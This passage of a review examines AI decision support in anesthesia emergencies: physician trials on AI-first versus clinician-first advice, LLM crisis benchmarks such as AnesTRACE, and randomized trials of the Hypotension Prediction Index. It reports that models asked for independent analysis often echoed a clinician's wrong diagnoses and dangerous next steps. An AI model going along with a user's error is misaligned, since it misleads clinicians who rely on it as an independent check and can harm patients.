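This probably explains the results of a trial with 70 US physicians, mostly in internal medicine. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues showed some physicians a customized GPT-4 model's analysis before they answered, while the others answered first. In both groups, the model then compared the two analyses and pointed out where they disagreed. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The difference between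 the AI-first and physician-first groups was not significant overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The model alone scored at least as well as either group, and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial could not measure how much harm the extra deference would do when the model was wrong.

The model may also copy the clinician if the clinician goes first. When physicians gave the model their own answers along with the case, its supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first.

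In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 model configurations on 61 published cases. They gave each model a clinician's list of diagnoses that left out the right one, and told it to do its own analysis. On average, the right diagnosis then appeared in the model's list 5.4 percentage points less often than when the model was given only the case. The loss was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while Gemini 3 Pro showed no clear loss. Some models also repeated dangerous next steps that the clinician had suggested. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three models on which the researchers tried it.

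A simpler remedy is for the clinician to commit to an answer but withhold it from the model until the model has produced its own, just as a team can withhold its conclusion from a colleague who comes to help. If the model's input includes the clinician's guess, the model's agreement is weak evidence that the guess is right.

### The time that checking takes

Every safeguard of this kind takes time. In the trial of the two sequences, physicians spent an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. That delay is minor in a ten-minute diagnostic exercise, but it would be serious for the South African doctors who had four minutes to find a blocked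 breathing tube.

Mastrianni and colleagues cite three laboratory experiments with non-experts that show how time pressure changes the effect of advice. In the first, people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation first. In the second, people who saw a wrong prediction at the start moved further away from it when they had more time. In the third, people decided before seeing the recommendation, and they were more likely to accept it when they had more time. Time pressure seems to make people stick with whichever answer came first, whether the AI's or their own. The trauma clinicians fit this pattern, since they mostly kept their early answers.

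The timing of the assistant's advice involves a similar trade-off. Early in a crisis, the assistant has few findings, so its advice is less reliable, but the team can still change its plan. Later, the advice is likely to be better, but someone may already have sent for blood or prepared the wrong drug. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that an assistant could instead estimate how long a missing test would take and how likely the result is to change the decision.

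Designers could also make checking quicker. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. A dose takes seconds to check when it is shown beside the patient's weight and the amount per kilogram. The amount of checking should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Stopping an anesthetic gas on a false suspicion does little harm, but nobody can take back an injected overdose. These designs are reasonable, but none of the experiments tested them.

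### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

Researchers often judge decision support by reliance, meaning how often people follow its advice. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field depends too heavily on this measure and on the related measures of trust, acceptance, and performance on the narrow task the AI was built for.

In the trauma experiment, 75% of the AI's recommendations were correct, but clinicians who had them available were right only about two thirds of the time, so following every recommendation would have improved their results. In the sepsis experiment, following every recommendation would have reduced the share of best treatments from 56% to 32%. Following only some of the advice therefore hurt clinicians' results in the trauma experiment but helped them in the sepsis experiment. The rate of agreement with the AI cannot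 by itself distinguish these cases.

Counting correct acceptances and correct rejections separately helps, but it still treats reliance as all or nothing. The sepsis physicians who moved to a neighboring square neither accepted nor rejected the advice. In the London simulation, physicians rejected most unsafe recommendations, yet their noradrenaline doses changed more after unsafe advice than after safe advice (0.08 compared with 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute). Wrong advice can also help, for instance if a mistaken diagnosis prompts a test that reveals the right one.

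They also object that experiments give the AI an artificial role. The participant reviews a case, stops, and reads the advice, whereas on a ward the advice may arrive as an alarm or after the clinician has already given the order. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized studies of diagnostic LLMs have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. Such studies don't measure how hard it is to read an answer while the patient's condition is changing.

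Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues do not want to abandon measures of reliance, and doing so would be a mistake for emergencies. If clinicians accept one in three recommendations for a thousandfold overdose, a hospital needs to know, however useful the assistant is otherwise. But a trial should also measure whether the patient receives the right treatment in time with good advice, with bad advice and with none. The trauma experiment came closest, since it included all three conditions and a running clock, but its participants chose answers on a screen rather than treating patients.

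## Benchmarks of AI models on anesthesia emergencies

In the experiments on how clinicians respond to wrong advice, researchers chose how many errors to include, so the results do not show how often real models make errors. Benchmarks, which score many models' answers to the same cases, can help estimate that rate.

### Seven crises from the Stanford manual

In March 2026, Hurley and colleagues published a test of 22 LLMs on seven emergencies from the Stanford manual: asystole (no electrical activity in the heart), pulseless ventricular tachycardia, an unstable slow heart rate, anaphylaxis, fire in the airway, malignant hyperthermia and local anesthetic poisoning. Cohen (2026) describes the method in *Summary of "Benchmarking Large Language Model Performance in Perioperative Crisis Responses"*. The researchers wrote a short case for each emergency and told the models to answer as an anesthesiologist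 would. A model had to name the emergency, give the time-critical steps and add actions for what was likely to happen next. Three of the researchers scored the answers against a rubric for each crisis, and their scores agreed closely. They deducted points for harmful advice, which a count of completed steps would miss.

The models did best on asystole and pulseless ventricular tachycardia, and worse on local anesthetic poisoning and airway fire. They generally scored higher on emergencies that can happen anywhere in a hospital than on those specific to anesthesia, such as malignant hyperthermia. This is likely because far more has been written about cardiac arrest, so the training data included more about it. If so, the models are weak in some of the same areas as clinicians, who also have less experience of rare crises.

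OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest and Meta's Llama 3.2 lowest. Much stronger models now exist, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer models may also perform equally well on familiar and unfamiliar emergencies.

Models with extra training on medical material also did worse than the larger general models they were built from, and this result has held up better. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports something similar for 14 newer models answering 3,076 medical questions. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, which nobody supplies in an emergency, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models specialized in medicine lost the most. Their training may have partly taught them how to take exams.

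### Decisions taken from recorded operations

A much larger benchmark, *AnesTRACE* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), followed in September 2026. It tested more than 30 models on public records of real operations. The cases come in two main forms.

To test single decisions, the researchers picked 493 moments from 467 operations when the record suggested a change in the patient, such as a persistently abnormal reading or a new test result. The model received a written description of the patient, the current treatment and the recent measurements. It had to predict the most important deterioration in the next five minutes, diagnose the present problem, and recommend treatment and a time to reassess.

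The 167 sequences come from 124 operations and contain 517 decisions, about three per sequence. Here the model started with only the procedure, the time and the trends in vital signs. It had to request any other information, such as the patient's history, the drugs running or the last treatment given. It could also search drug labels, clinical guidelines, a standard anesthesia textbook and the PubMed database of medical research. After each answer, the model received the next part of the record and had to decide again.

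A separate AI model graded each plan as safe or as containing a minor, major or critical error. Errors included dangerous actions, wrong doses, harmful delays and serious omissions. In one sequence, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recommended treatment three times for a patient donating a kidney. The grader rated the first and third plans safe but recorded a minor error in the second, because its threshold for intervening could have delayed treatment. The error rates below count only major and critical errors.

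| Model | Serious errors, single decisions | Serious errors, sequences | Quality in sequences (out of 100) | 95% of sequence answers arrived within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 17.5% | 82.7 | 74.3 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.4% | 24.3% | 79.4 | 69.2 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8% | 19.2% | 80.0 | 14.4 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 38.5% | 66.1 | 101.4 seconds |
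| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.1% | 40.1% | 67.1 | 22.9 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.6% | 32.5% | 69.5 | 34.4 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.7% | 61.9% | 55.1 | 27.2 seconds |
| Morpheus-32B (anesthesia model) | 56.9% | 66.0% | 46.2 | 86.9 seconds |

GPT-6 Astra made the fewest serious errors on both single decisions and sequences, but its error rate rose from 3.4% on single decisions to 17.5% in sequences. Claude Fable 5's rate rose from 9.4% to 24.3%. At 17.5% per decision, about 44% of three-decision sequences would contain at least one serious error if errors occurred independently. Errors probably cluster in the harder cases, which would make the true share lower.

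The two rates are not quite comparable because the single-decision rate covers plans for reassessment as well as treatment, and models made fewer errors on reassessment. But even if all of GPT-6 Astra's errors were in its treatment plans, its error rate on treatment would be only about 7%.

Part of the increase may come from models having to ask for information. GPT-6 Astra gathered about 62% of the relevant patient facts before answering, by an automatic and fairly rough count. Missing facts can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Fable 5 gathered 84% and still made more serious errors. Baichuan-M2, a medical model, gathered 96% and made serious errors in two thirds of its decisions.

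Emergency departments pose a similar problem. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned 9,302 real chest pain visits into cases in which a model had to order tests and decide when to stop. The best model was right in only about half of the cases, and each model missed between 24% and 45% of the time-critical diagnoses.

### What the models got wrong

GPT-6 Astra rarely chose the wrong treatment in the AnesTRACE sequences. Of the answers the grader faulted, about half mainly misjudged how severe the problem was, 23% left out a necessary action, and 2% proposed an inappropriate one. A checklist could catch many of the omissions, but misjudged severity is harder to catch because advice to watch and wait can sound sensible while the patient is getting worse.

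The grader also faulted some sequences as a whole. In 28% of GPT-6 Astra's faulted sequences and 41% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, the main fault was ignoring new evidence. This resembles a fixation error, although the causes may be quite different in a model. An assistant that has followed the case from the start may stick to its first diagnosis, which matters if the team plans to use it as an independent check on their own.

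These results also depended on written input. In separate tests of how well models read images, GPT-6 Astra read values from plots of vital signs correctly 91.5% of the time. But when it had to draw a box around a structure on an ultrasound image of the heart, the overlap between its box and the correct one averaged only 32% of the area the two covered together. Five smaller models also made the same single decisions twice, once with plots and once with the measurements written out. Serious errors were 5 to 15 percentage points less common with the written version. A hospital would therefore do better to connect an assistant directly to the monitors' data than to point a camera at the screen.

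### Speed

The researchers set a target of 30 seconds per answer, on the advice of an anesthesiologist who worked with them. This target is one expert's judgment, and the right limit surely varies with the emergency. The researchers compared it with each model's 95th-percentile response time, the time within which 95% of its answers arrived. This is a better measure for emergencies than the average, because a team needs to know how long it may have to wait.

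For GPT-6 Astra in sequences, that time was 74.3 seconds, including looking things up. One such answer would have taken almost a third of the four minutes the South African doctors had in their simulation, and they would still have had to read and check it.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 14.4 seconds by the same measure. Its quality score was less than three points below GPT-6 Astra's, and its serious error rate was 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for GPT-6 Astra. For an unstable patient, the faster model might well be the better choice. On single decisions, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made over four times as many serious errors as GPT-6 Astra, which narrowly missed the target at 33.4 seconds.

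These times depend on the companies' servers as well as on the models. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning where possible. Turning it on might reduce errors but would slow the answers.

A strict time limit can also lead to a poor choice of model. Huang and colleagues call Qwen3.5-9B the most practical starting point for a hospital that wants to run a general model on its own computers, although they stress that it is far from ready for patient care. It met the target at 27.2 seconds, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B missed it by about four seconds. But few clinicians would choose the smaller model to save seven seconds, because the larger one made roughly half as many serious errors in sequences.

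### Taking away the reference sources

The most useful test for anyone considering pairing an AI model with an emergency manual used Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers reran the sequences, removing one kind of help at a time.

| What the model could use | Serious errors | Quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 32.5% | 69.1 |
| No record of its own earlier answers | 35.3% | 63.8 |
| No reference sources | 43.8% | 63.2 |
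| No requests for patient information | 54.3% | 48.7 |
| None of these | 57.4% | 37.9 |

Serious errors rose from 32.5% to 43.8% without the drug labels, guidelines, textbook and research database, or about one more in every nine decisions. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large across 517 decisions. The result supports giving a model vetted guidance to consult instead of relying on its training. *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* (Széll, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit from guidelines for questions about orthopedic anesthesia, although consistent, well-liked answers are not necessarily safe.

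Even with every source available, nearly a third of the model's decisions contained a serious error. Losing access to patient information worsened its decisions about twice as much as losing the references. Without information on which drugs the patient is receiving, a model can apply a sound guideline to the wrong situation.

The test shares a weakness with the checklist trials. The grader was given passages from the same textbook the model could consult, so a model that consulted it was more likely to give the expected answer. The researchers tested only one model with the textbook, and a stronger one might gain less because it can already answer more questions without it. The model also wrote its own advice from the sources, which can introduce errors. An assistant that displays a reviewed page unchanged would avoid those errors, but the experiment did not include one.

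### How far to trust the scores

In AnesTRACE, the model's advice could not affect the patient, because the next measurements were always those recorded after the real team's treatment. A fall in blood pressure therefore still appeared at the next decision even if the model's advice would have prevented it, and the effects of a dangerous dose recommended by the model never appeared.

Other researchers have tried to overcome the limits of recorded cases in different ways. *Asclepius* (2026) simulates an emergency department in which several patients arrive over a shift, test results take time, and patients deteriorate while the model works. Delay can therefore harm the simulated patients, but the results are only as realistic as the simulator. *RealICU* (2026) uses real intensive care records and has physicians judge the right course with hindsight, while the model is given only what was known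 at the time. This avoids assuming that the original team's decisions were correct, but the patient still can't respond to the model's decisions.

The AI grader is another source of uncertainty. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on about 7,000 graded examples that anesthesiologists had reviewed and 4,000 pairs of answers that they had ranked. The correlation between the model's safety ratings and those of anesthesiologists, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, was 0.80 for sequences but only 0.51 for single decisions. GPT-6 Astra's 3.4% therefore comes from the less reliable ratings. Even a high correlation does not guarantee an accurate error rate, because a grader can rank answers well while being too strict or too lenient with all of them.

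This check covered 217 answers, each rated by one anesthesiologist, so it could not measure how closely the anesthesiologists agreed with each other. All the answers came from five of the weaker models. No one has tested whether the grader can recognize a subtle error by GPT-6 Astra, or a good plan that differs from the reference answer.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro may also have had an advantage, because it drafted candidate questions and answers for the benchmark it was later tested on, as well as the grader's training examples. Eleven anesthesiologists reviewed and corrected the benchmark material, but they spent an average of 48 seconds on each item, and five of them had no more than three years of experience. Reviewers working that quickly could have left in answers that reflected the model's own style or gaps in its knowledge.

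No clinician answered the AnesTRACE cases, so we can't tell whether 17.5% is better or worse than an anesthesiologist would do. A human comparison can make a mediocre-looking score look better. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0 on OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. That benchmark covers consultations, paperwork and research, so it does not show how anesthesiologists would compare with a model during an operation. AnesTRACE also didn't test clinicians working with the models, so it doesn't show how many of the models' errors a clinician would catch before they reached a patient.

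The benchmark also includes few of the crises that hospital emergency manuals cover. Most of its events are common problems such as low blood pressure, low oxygen and abnormal heart rates, and Huang and colleagues call for more rare and high-risk cases. Hurley and colleagues tested models on rare crises, but those models are now obsolete. Newer versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 have appeared, and apparently no one has published results for them on either benchmark. It is therefore unknown how well the best current models would handle an airway fire or malignant hyperthermia.

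## Trials of AI alarms during real surgery

In the benchmarks, a model's advice never reached a patient. Researchers have given software that predicts low blood pressure (hypotension) during an operation a harder test, in randomized trials during real surgery. This software does much less than an LLM, since it only raises an alarm about one kind of problem, although most of the trials paired the alarm with a treatment plan.

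### How the software predicts a fall in pressure

*AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a 2025 review, describes the Hypotension Prediction Index as the first AI model for this purpose to reach the market. Edwards Lifesciences launched it as part of a monitor. The software analyzes the arterial pressure waveform, a curve of how blood pressure rises and falls with each heartbeat, usually measured through a thin tube in an artery. According to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the developers used machine learning to choose 23 waveform features from more than 2.6 million candidates. A statistical formula combines them into a score from 0 to 100.

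A high score means the patient's mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) will probably fall below 65 mmHg and stay there for at least a minute. The developers designed the index to give 5 to 15 minutes' notice. When the score reaches 85, the monitor sounds an alarm. If the score stays there for 40 seconds, a window appears with suggested treatment. The monitor also displays measurements that help the anesthesiologist decide whether the patient needs fluid, a drug that tightens the blood vessels (a vasopressor), or a drug that strengthens the heartbeat.

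### Two early trials with opposite results

*The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery* (Wijnberge, Schenk and colleagues, 2019) gives the protocol for an early trial in Amsterdam. The results followed in *Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (2020). The analysis covered 60 patients having planned operations other than heart surgery. For one group, anesthesiologists had the index and a treatment protocol to follow when it exceeded 85, while the other group received usual care. Median time with low blood pressure was 8.0 minutes in the first group and 32.7 minutes in the second, according to *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*.

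The difference is large, but only the first group had a prediction and a protocol. The anesthesiologists also knew which group each patient was in, so those with the index might have watched blood pressure more closely regardless of the score.

Maheshwari and colleagues tested the same index in 214 patients and published their results the same year. A score above 85 was again the signal to treat. This time, patients whose anesthesiologists had the index spent no less time with low blood pressure than the other patients.

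Clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts. Maheshwari and colleagues suggested that the warnings came too late, that the treatment plan was too complicated, or that clinicians ignored them. In a later analysis of the same data, the index was associated with less hypotension when the researchers counted only episodes in which clinicians responded to the alarm. *Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy*, a 2023 trial in chest surgery, cites this as evidence that a monitor's benefit depends on how the clinician responds to it.

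That reading is plausible, but the analysis has the same weakness as the per-protocol result in the German folder trial. Clinicians chose which alarms to treat. They may have responded mostly when blood pressure was falling slowly and they were free to act, and those patients might have done better anyway.

### Less low pressure, but no better outcomes

Later trials have mostly matched the Amsterdam result. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* pooled 11 randomized trials with 789 patients. Patients treated with the index spent about 16 fewer minutes with low blood pressure (95% confidence interval 7 to 26) and had about three fewer episodes each.

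Anesthesiologists try to prevent low blood pressure during surgery because patients who have it are more likely to suffer kidney injury, heart damage or death afterward. The largest trial, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), therefore measured patient outcomes. It randomized patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, all of which already had experience with the index, and analyzed 917 patients with a median age of about 70. Under the protocol, anesthesiologists were to consider fluid or drugs when the score passed 80, depending on the other measurements. The staff who assessed complications did not know which group a patient was in.

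| Outcome | With the index | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Received drugs to support blood pressure or the heart | 89.1% | 76.9% |

Only the difference in drugs was statistically significant, but the trial does not rule out a useful effect on the kidneys. The researchers had planned for a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, which is a large effect to expect from an alarm. The confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.54 to 1.49, so the index could have reduced the risk of kidney injury by as much as 46% or raised it by as much as 49%.

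The researchers also did not record blood pressure during the operations or how closely clinicians followed the protocol. These gaps matter because the index apparently didn't help patients, and without those data nobody can tell why. Clinicians might have disregarded the alarms, acted on them without reducing hypotension, or reduced hypotension without any benefit to the kidneys. The extra drugs show that clinicians in the index group did behave differently, so disregarded alarms can't fully explain the result.

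A second possibility is that usual care was already good. Nearly half of the patients in the comparison group had another kind of advanced monitor that measured the heart's output. When Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues left those patients out, the result hardly changed, which counts against this explanation.

The extra drugs may also have done some harm that canceled out a benefit. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which heavy use of vasopressors and reduced use of fluid were associated with more kidney injury. But sicker patients need more of these drugs, so these studies are weak evidence of harm.

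Perhaps low blood pressure is partly a sign of a frail patient or a difficult operation, and correcting it helps less than one would expect from the statistics. Critical Care Reviews' *HISTAP trial* points out that much of the earlier evidence linking low pressure to complications was observational, so it could not prove that raising the pressure helps.

The same Spanish group led a meta-analysis that reached the same conclusion. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight trials of abdominal surgery with 1,534 patients. Patients managed with the index spent about 20 fewer minutes with low blood pressure, but kidney injury, complications, deaths and length of stay did not differ significantly. This adds little independent confirmation, because the large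 trial supplied 917 of the 1,310 patients in the analysis of these outcomes. The reviewers judged the blood pressure results to be at high risk of bias, mainly because clinicians knew which patients had the index.

*Year in Review 2025* describes a smaller trial in lung surgery that measured both blood pressure and kidney injury. Patients treated with the index had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure, but 5 of 75 developed kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 under standard care. The trial could not have detected a moderate benefit with so few injuries, though it does show that patients can have less hypotension without an obvious gain for their kidneys.

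The clearest benefit that patients could feel was in cesarean sections under spinal anesthesia, which often lowers the mother's blood pressure and makes her feel sick. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* reports a 2026 trial that analyzed 96 women. Those treated using the index, which was calculated from continuous finger-cuff readings, had much less hypotension and significantly less nausea and vomiting. If clinicians in the other group relied on an ordinary arm cuff, which measures pressure only at intervals, some of the benefit may have come from better measurement rather than prediction.

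### Whether the index adds anything to the pressure reading

The most serious criticism of the index is that it does little more than repeat the current mean pressure. An anesthesiologist who sees a mean pressure of 70 mmHg and falling can suspect, without AI, that it will soon be below 65.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, trace the problem to how the developers chose their training examples. For examples of moments not followed by hypotension, the developers used only stretches in which the mean pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. They left out patients whose pressure dipped to, say, 72 and then recovered by itself. In a real operation, a pressure of 72 is often not followed by hypotension, but in the remaining data it always was, so the model could score almost perfectly by learning that one rule.

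*The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, an editorial on the criticism of the index, questions its published accuracy. At one threshold, the index appeared to detect about 55% of episodes 15 minutes ahead with no false alarms. The editorial calls this unlikely in an operating room, where sudden bleeding or something the surgeon does can lower pressure.

The index rises and falls with the current pressure, as it should if the criticism is right. The 2025 review cites a study of 100 patients in which the rank correlation between the two was 0.99, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. That study's title calls the index and a plain pressure threshold "equally effective" in predicting hypotension.

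The developers replied with a new test of the index. The original validation had worked backward, from episodes of hypotension to the minutes before them. In *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, Davies, Sessler and Jian (2024) also worked forward from every reading to what happened next, as a clinician has to, and found that the index still predicted hypotension well. Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in a related conference abstract, *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index*, that the original validation had left out a "grey zone" of uncertain readings. Four of the abstract's ten authors worked for Edwards.

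The reply answers the criticism that the index works only on its hand-picked examples. It doesn't answer the criticism that a pressure reading would work as well, because pressure also predicts hypotension when the analysis runs forward in time. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, still argued that the selection of examples may have forced the algorithm to learn almost entirely from pressure.

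Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of alarm directly in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*. Their Dutch group included several people from the Amsterdam trial. They used recordings from 91 operations in which the clinicians could not see the index, and they counted an alarm as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began.

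| Alarm | Average warning | Alarms followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index reaches 85 | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 70 mmHg | 1.8 minutes | 32% | 1.4% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 75 mmHg | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

The index's immediate alarm performed much like a plain pressure alarm set at 72 mmHg. The pop-up window gave far fewer false alarms than the pressure alarms now in use. But when Rellum and colleagues made the pressure alarm wait 40 seconds too, the difference largely disappeared. The advantage seems to come from the delay, which any monitor could use.

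All the alarms gave much less warning than the advertised 5 to 15 minutes. This is partly due to the strict definition, since an early alarm that stopped and started again would be counted only from the restart. Even so, two and a half minutes is little time to notice an alarm, work out the cause, give a drug and wait for it to take effect. This is consistent with what Maheshwari and colleagues suspected, that some warnings came too late.

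The earlier trials could still be right about hypotension. An alarm at about 72 mmHg with a treatment plan may well prevent low pressure, whether or not the alarm contains AI. A useful experiment would give two groups the same treatment plan, one with the index and the other with a delayed pressure alarm. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, a German pilot trial, did part of this by comparing usual care, a treatment plan alone, and the plan with the index. It reports less hypotension with the combination, but it had only about 25 patients per group and no group with a plain early alarm.

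### Alarms and manuals both need someone to act

An alarm goes off without anyone having to think of it, which removes several of the reasons clinicians don't open manuals. Yet clinicians in the Maheshwari trial treated the patient after only about half of the alerts. Similarly, the German teams with a folder used the right aid in only about half of their scenarios. These are different measures, so the match is partly a coincidence, but getting a clinician's attention evidently isn't enough to get a response.

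Clinicians can be right to ignore an alarm. In the Dutch recordings, no hypotension followed about two thirds of the index's immediate alarms. A clinician who looks at the patient, sees that the surgeon has just stopped pressing on a large vein and decides to wait may be using the judgment that human oversight requires. Treating every alarm would mean giving drugs to many patients who did not need them. How often clinicians follow an alarm, like how often they rely on AI advice, is therefore a poor measure of how good the alarm or advice is.

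Frequent false alarms also make the correct ones easier to miss. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* studied the index in intensive care patients on dialysis and found a median of 41 alarms an hour, 23 of them false. That is about one alarm every 90 seconds, too many for anyone to investigate. When the correct ones sounded, the mean pressure averaged 63 mmHg, already below the limit. These patients were far less stable than most people having surgery, so an operating room should have fewer alarms.

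The editorial on the selection problem also describes a 1,598-patient trial of a simpler system, which displayed an alert and paged the clinician when systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure during each heartbeat) fell below 80 mmHg. The alerts did not reduce hypotension or shorten hospital stays, possibly because the pressure was already low when they arrived.

Developers have tried to make the alarm easier to act on. *Hypotension prediction index smart alerts and trends to improve compliance* (Guerra-Londono, Hand and colleagues, 2025) tested the feasibility of a version that points to the likely cause of the predicted fall in blood pressure, because clinicians had followed earlier treatment plans only about half the time. This moves the product from warning toward diagnosis. After a warning alone, clinicians still have to look for the cause, but if they are told that the patient needs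 fluid, they may stop looking for the bleeding.

### What only a live trial could reveal

In the 2025 review, the index's pooled accuracy score was 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A benchmark that measured only accuracy would have counted this as a success. The smaller trials found less hypotension, which a simulation could have suggested too, since a manikin's blood pressure can respond to treatment. Only the trials with real patients could show that kidney injuries and deaths did not clearly fall. An AI assistant for emergencies could likewise give accurate advice that clinicians follow without improving patients' outcomes.

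Live trials can also show how clinicians respond to an alarm in the third hour of a routine operation, when nobody has told them to expect a crisis. That situation is hard to reproduce in a simulation. But researchers have to record the responses, and the largest trial did not. A log of each alarm, the clinicians' response and the patient's blood pressure over the next ten minutes would have shown which step failed.

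This kind of trial is possible because low blood pressure is common during surgery. In the Dutch recordings, 80 of the 91 patients had at least one episode. Malignant hyperthermia is so rare that a trial of an assistant for it could enroll 917 surgical patients without any of them having a case.

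## Differences between a manual and an AI assistant, and the rules on human oversight

Some crises are too rare to study in live trials, so some of the evidence about how AI assistants would perform in them has to come from research on manuals. How well that research applies depends on how similar the two tools are.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Specialists review a manual page months before the crisis, with the guidelines at hand and no patient waiting. During the crisis, the team only has to check that the page is the right one and up to date. If an assistant writes new text, someone in the room has to review it during the emergency. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a wider change in clinicians' work, from making decisions to reviewing AI output. It warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

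A manual also has the same text every time. People who have rehearsed with a page know where to find the dose and may notice if a line looks wrong. When someone finds a mistake, the hospital can correct every copy. An LLM may answer the same question differently each time, so a good answer in rehearsal does not guarantee a good one in a crisis.

Clinicians know that a printed page contains nothing about the patient, so they expect to adjust for a small child or an allergy. An assistant connected to the monitors and the medical record can make some of those adjustments itself. The team then has to check which data it used, such as whether it had the right weight or a record that the surgeons had just inflated the abdomen. Missing data is hard to notice unless the screen flags it.

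People may also watch the patient less closely when software is monitoring the patient too. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people monitoring an automated system noticed failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves.

A manual's main weakness is that it does nothing until someone opens it. An assistant that raises the alarm unprompted would avoid this problem, but a team used to its alerts may take silence to mean that all is well, a risk that an unopened manual doesn't pose. An early alert may also fix the team's attention on one explanation before anyone has examined the patient.

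Finally, an AI system's errors are harder to anticipate than a manual's. *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025) describes an algorithm for predicting sepsis that had learned to treat antibiotic use as a sign of the disease. It sometimes gave no alert until a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a flaw that a clinician could hardly have guessed from looking at the screen.

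Most of these differences depend on how developers design the assistant. If it only displays reviewed pages on request, the research on manuals applies fairly directly. The more it writes and decides for itself, the less that research applies.

### One case, three designs

In a hypothetical case, a 70 kg patient is having a gallbladder removed by keyhole surgery under a volatile anesthetic. Exhaled carbon dioxide keeps climbing even though the anesthesiologist has increased ventilation, and the heart rate has risen to 120. The temperature is normal. This could be malignant hyperthermia, or the patient could be absorbing the carbon dioxide that the surgeons have pumped into the abdomen. The anesthesiologist can spare about 30 seconds to check whatever the assistant offers. No experiment has compared the three designs below, so the judgments about them are inferences from the studies of manuals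 and AI advice.

In the simplest design, the anesthesiologist says "malignant hyperthermia" and the assistant displays the hospital's reviewed page with the dantrolene dose already calculated. Thirty seconds is enough to read the title and date, check the weight and repeat the calculation (2.5 mg per kg for 70 kg is 175 mg). This design saves the time spent looking for the page and prevents some arithmetic errors. But if someone had recorded the patient's weight in pounds, the software might treat 154 as kilograms and display 385 mg, so it should always show the weight beside the dose. The design also doesn't test the diagnosis, so if the gas in the abdomen is the cause, the team gets the wrong page sooner.

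In the second design, the assistant also reads the page aloud and tracks the steps. The text is still reviewed, but the tracking also has to be checked. For example, someone can glance at the anesthesia machine to see whether the volatile anesthetic is off. In 30 seconds they could confirm two or three such steps, but probably not the whole list. Reading aloud and timing the doses should reduce omissions.

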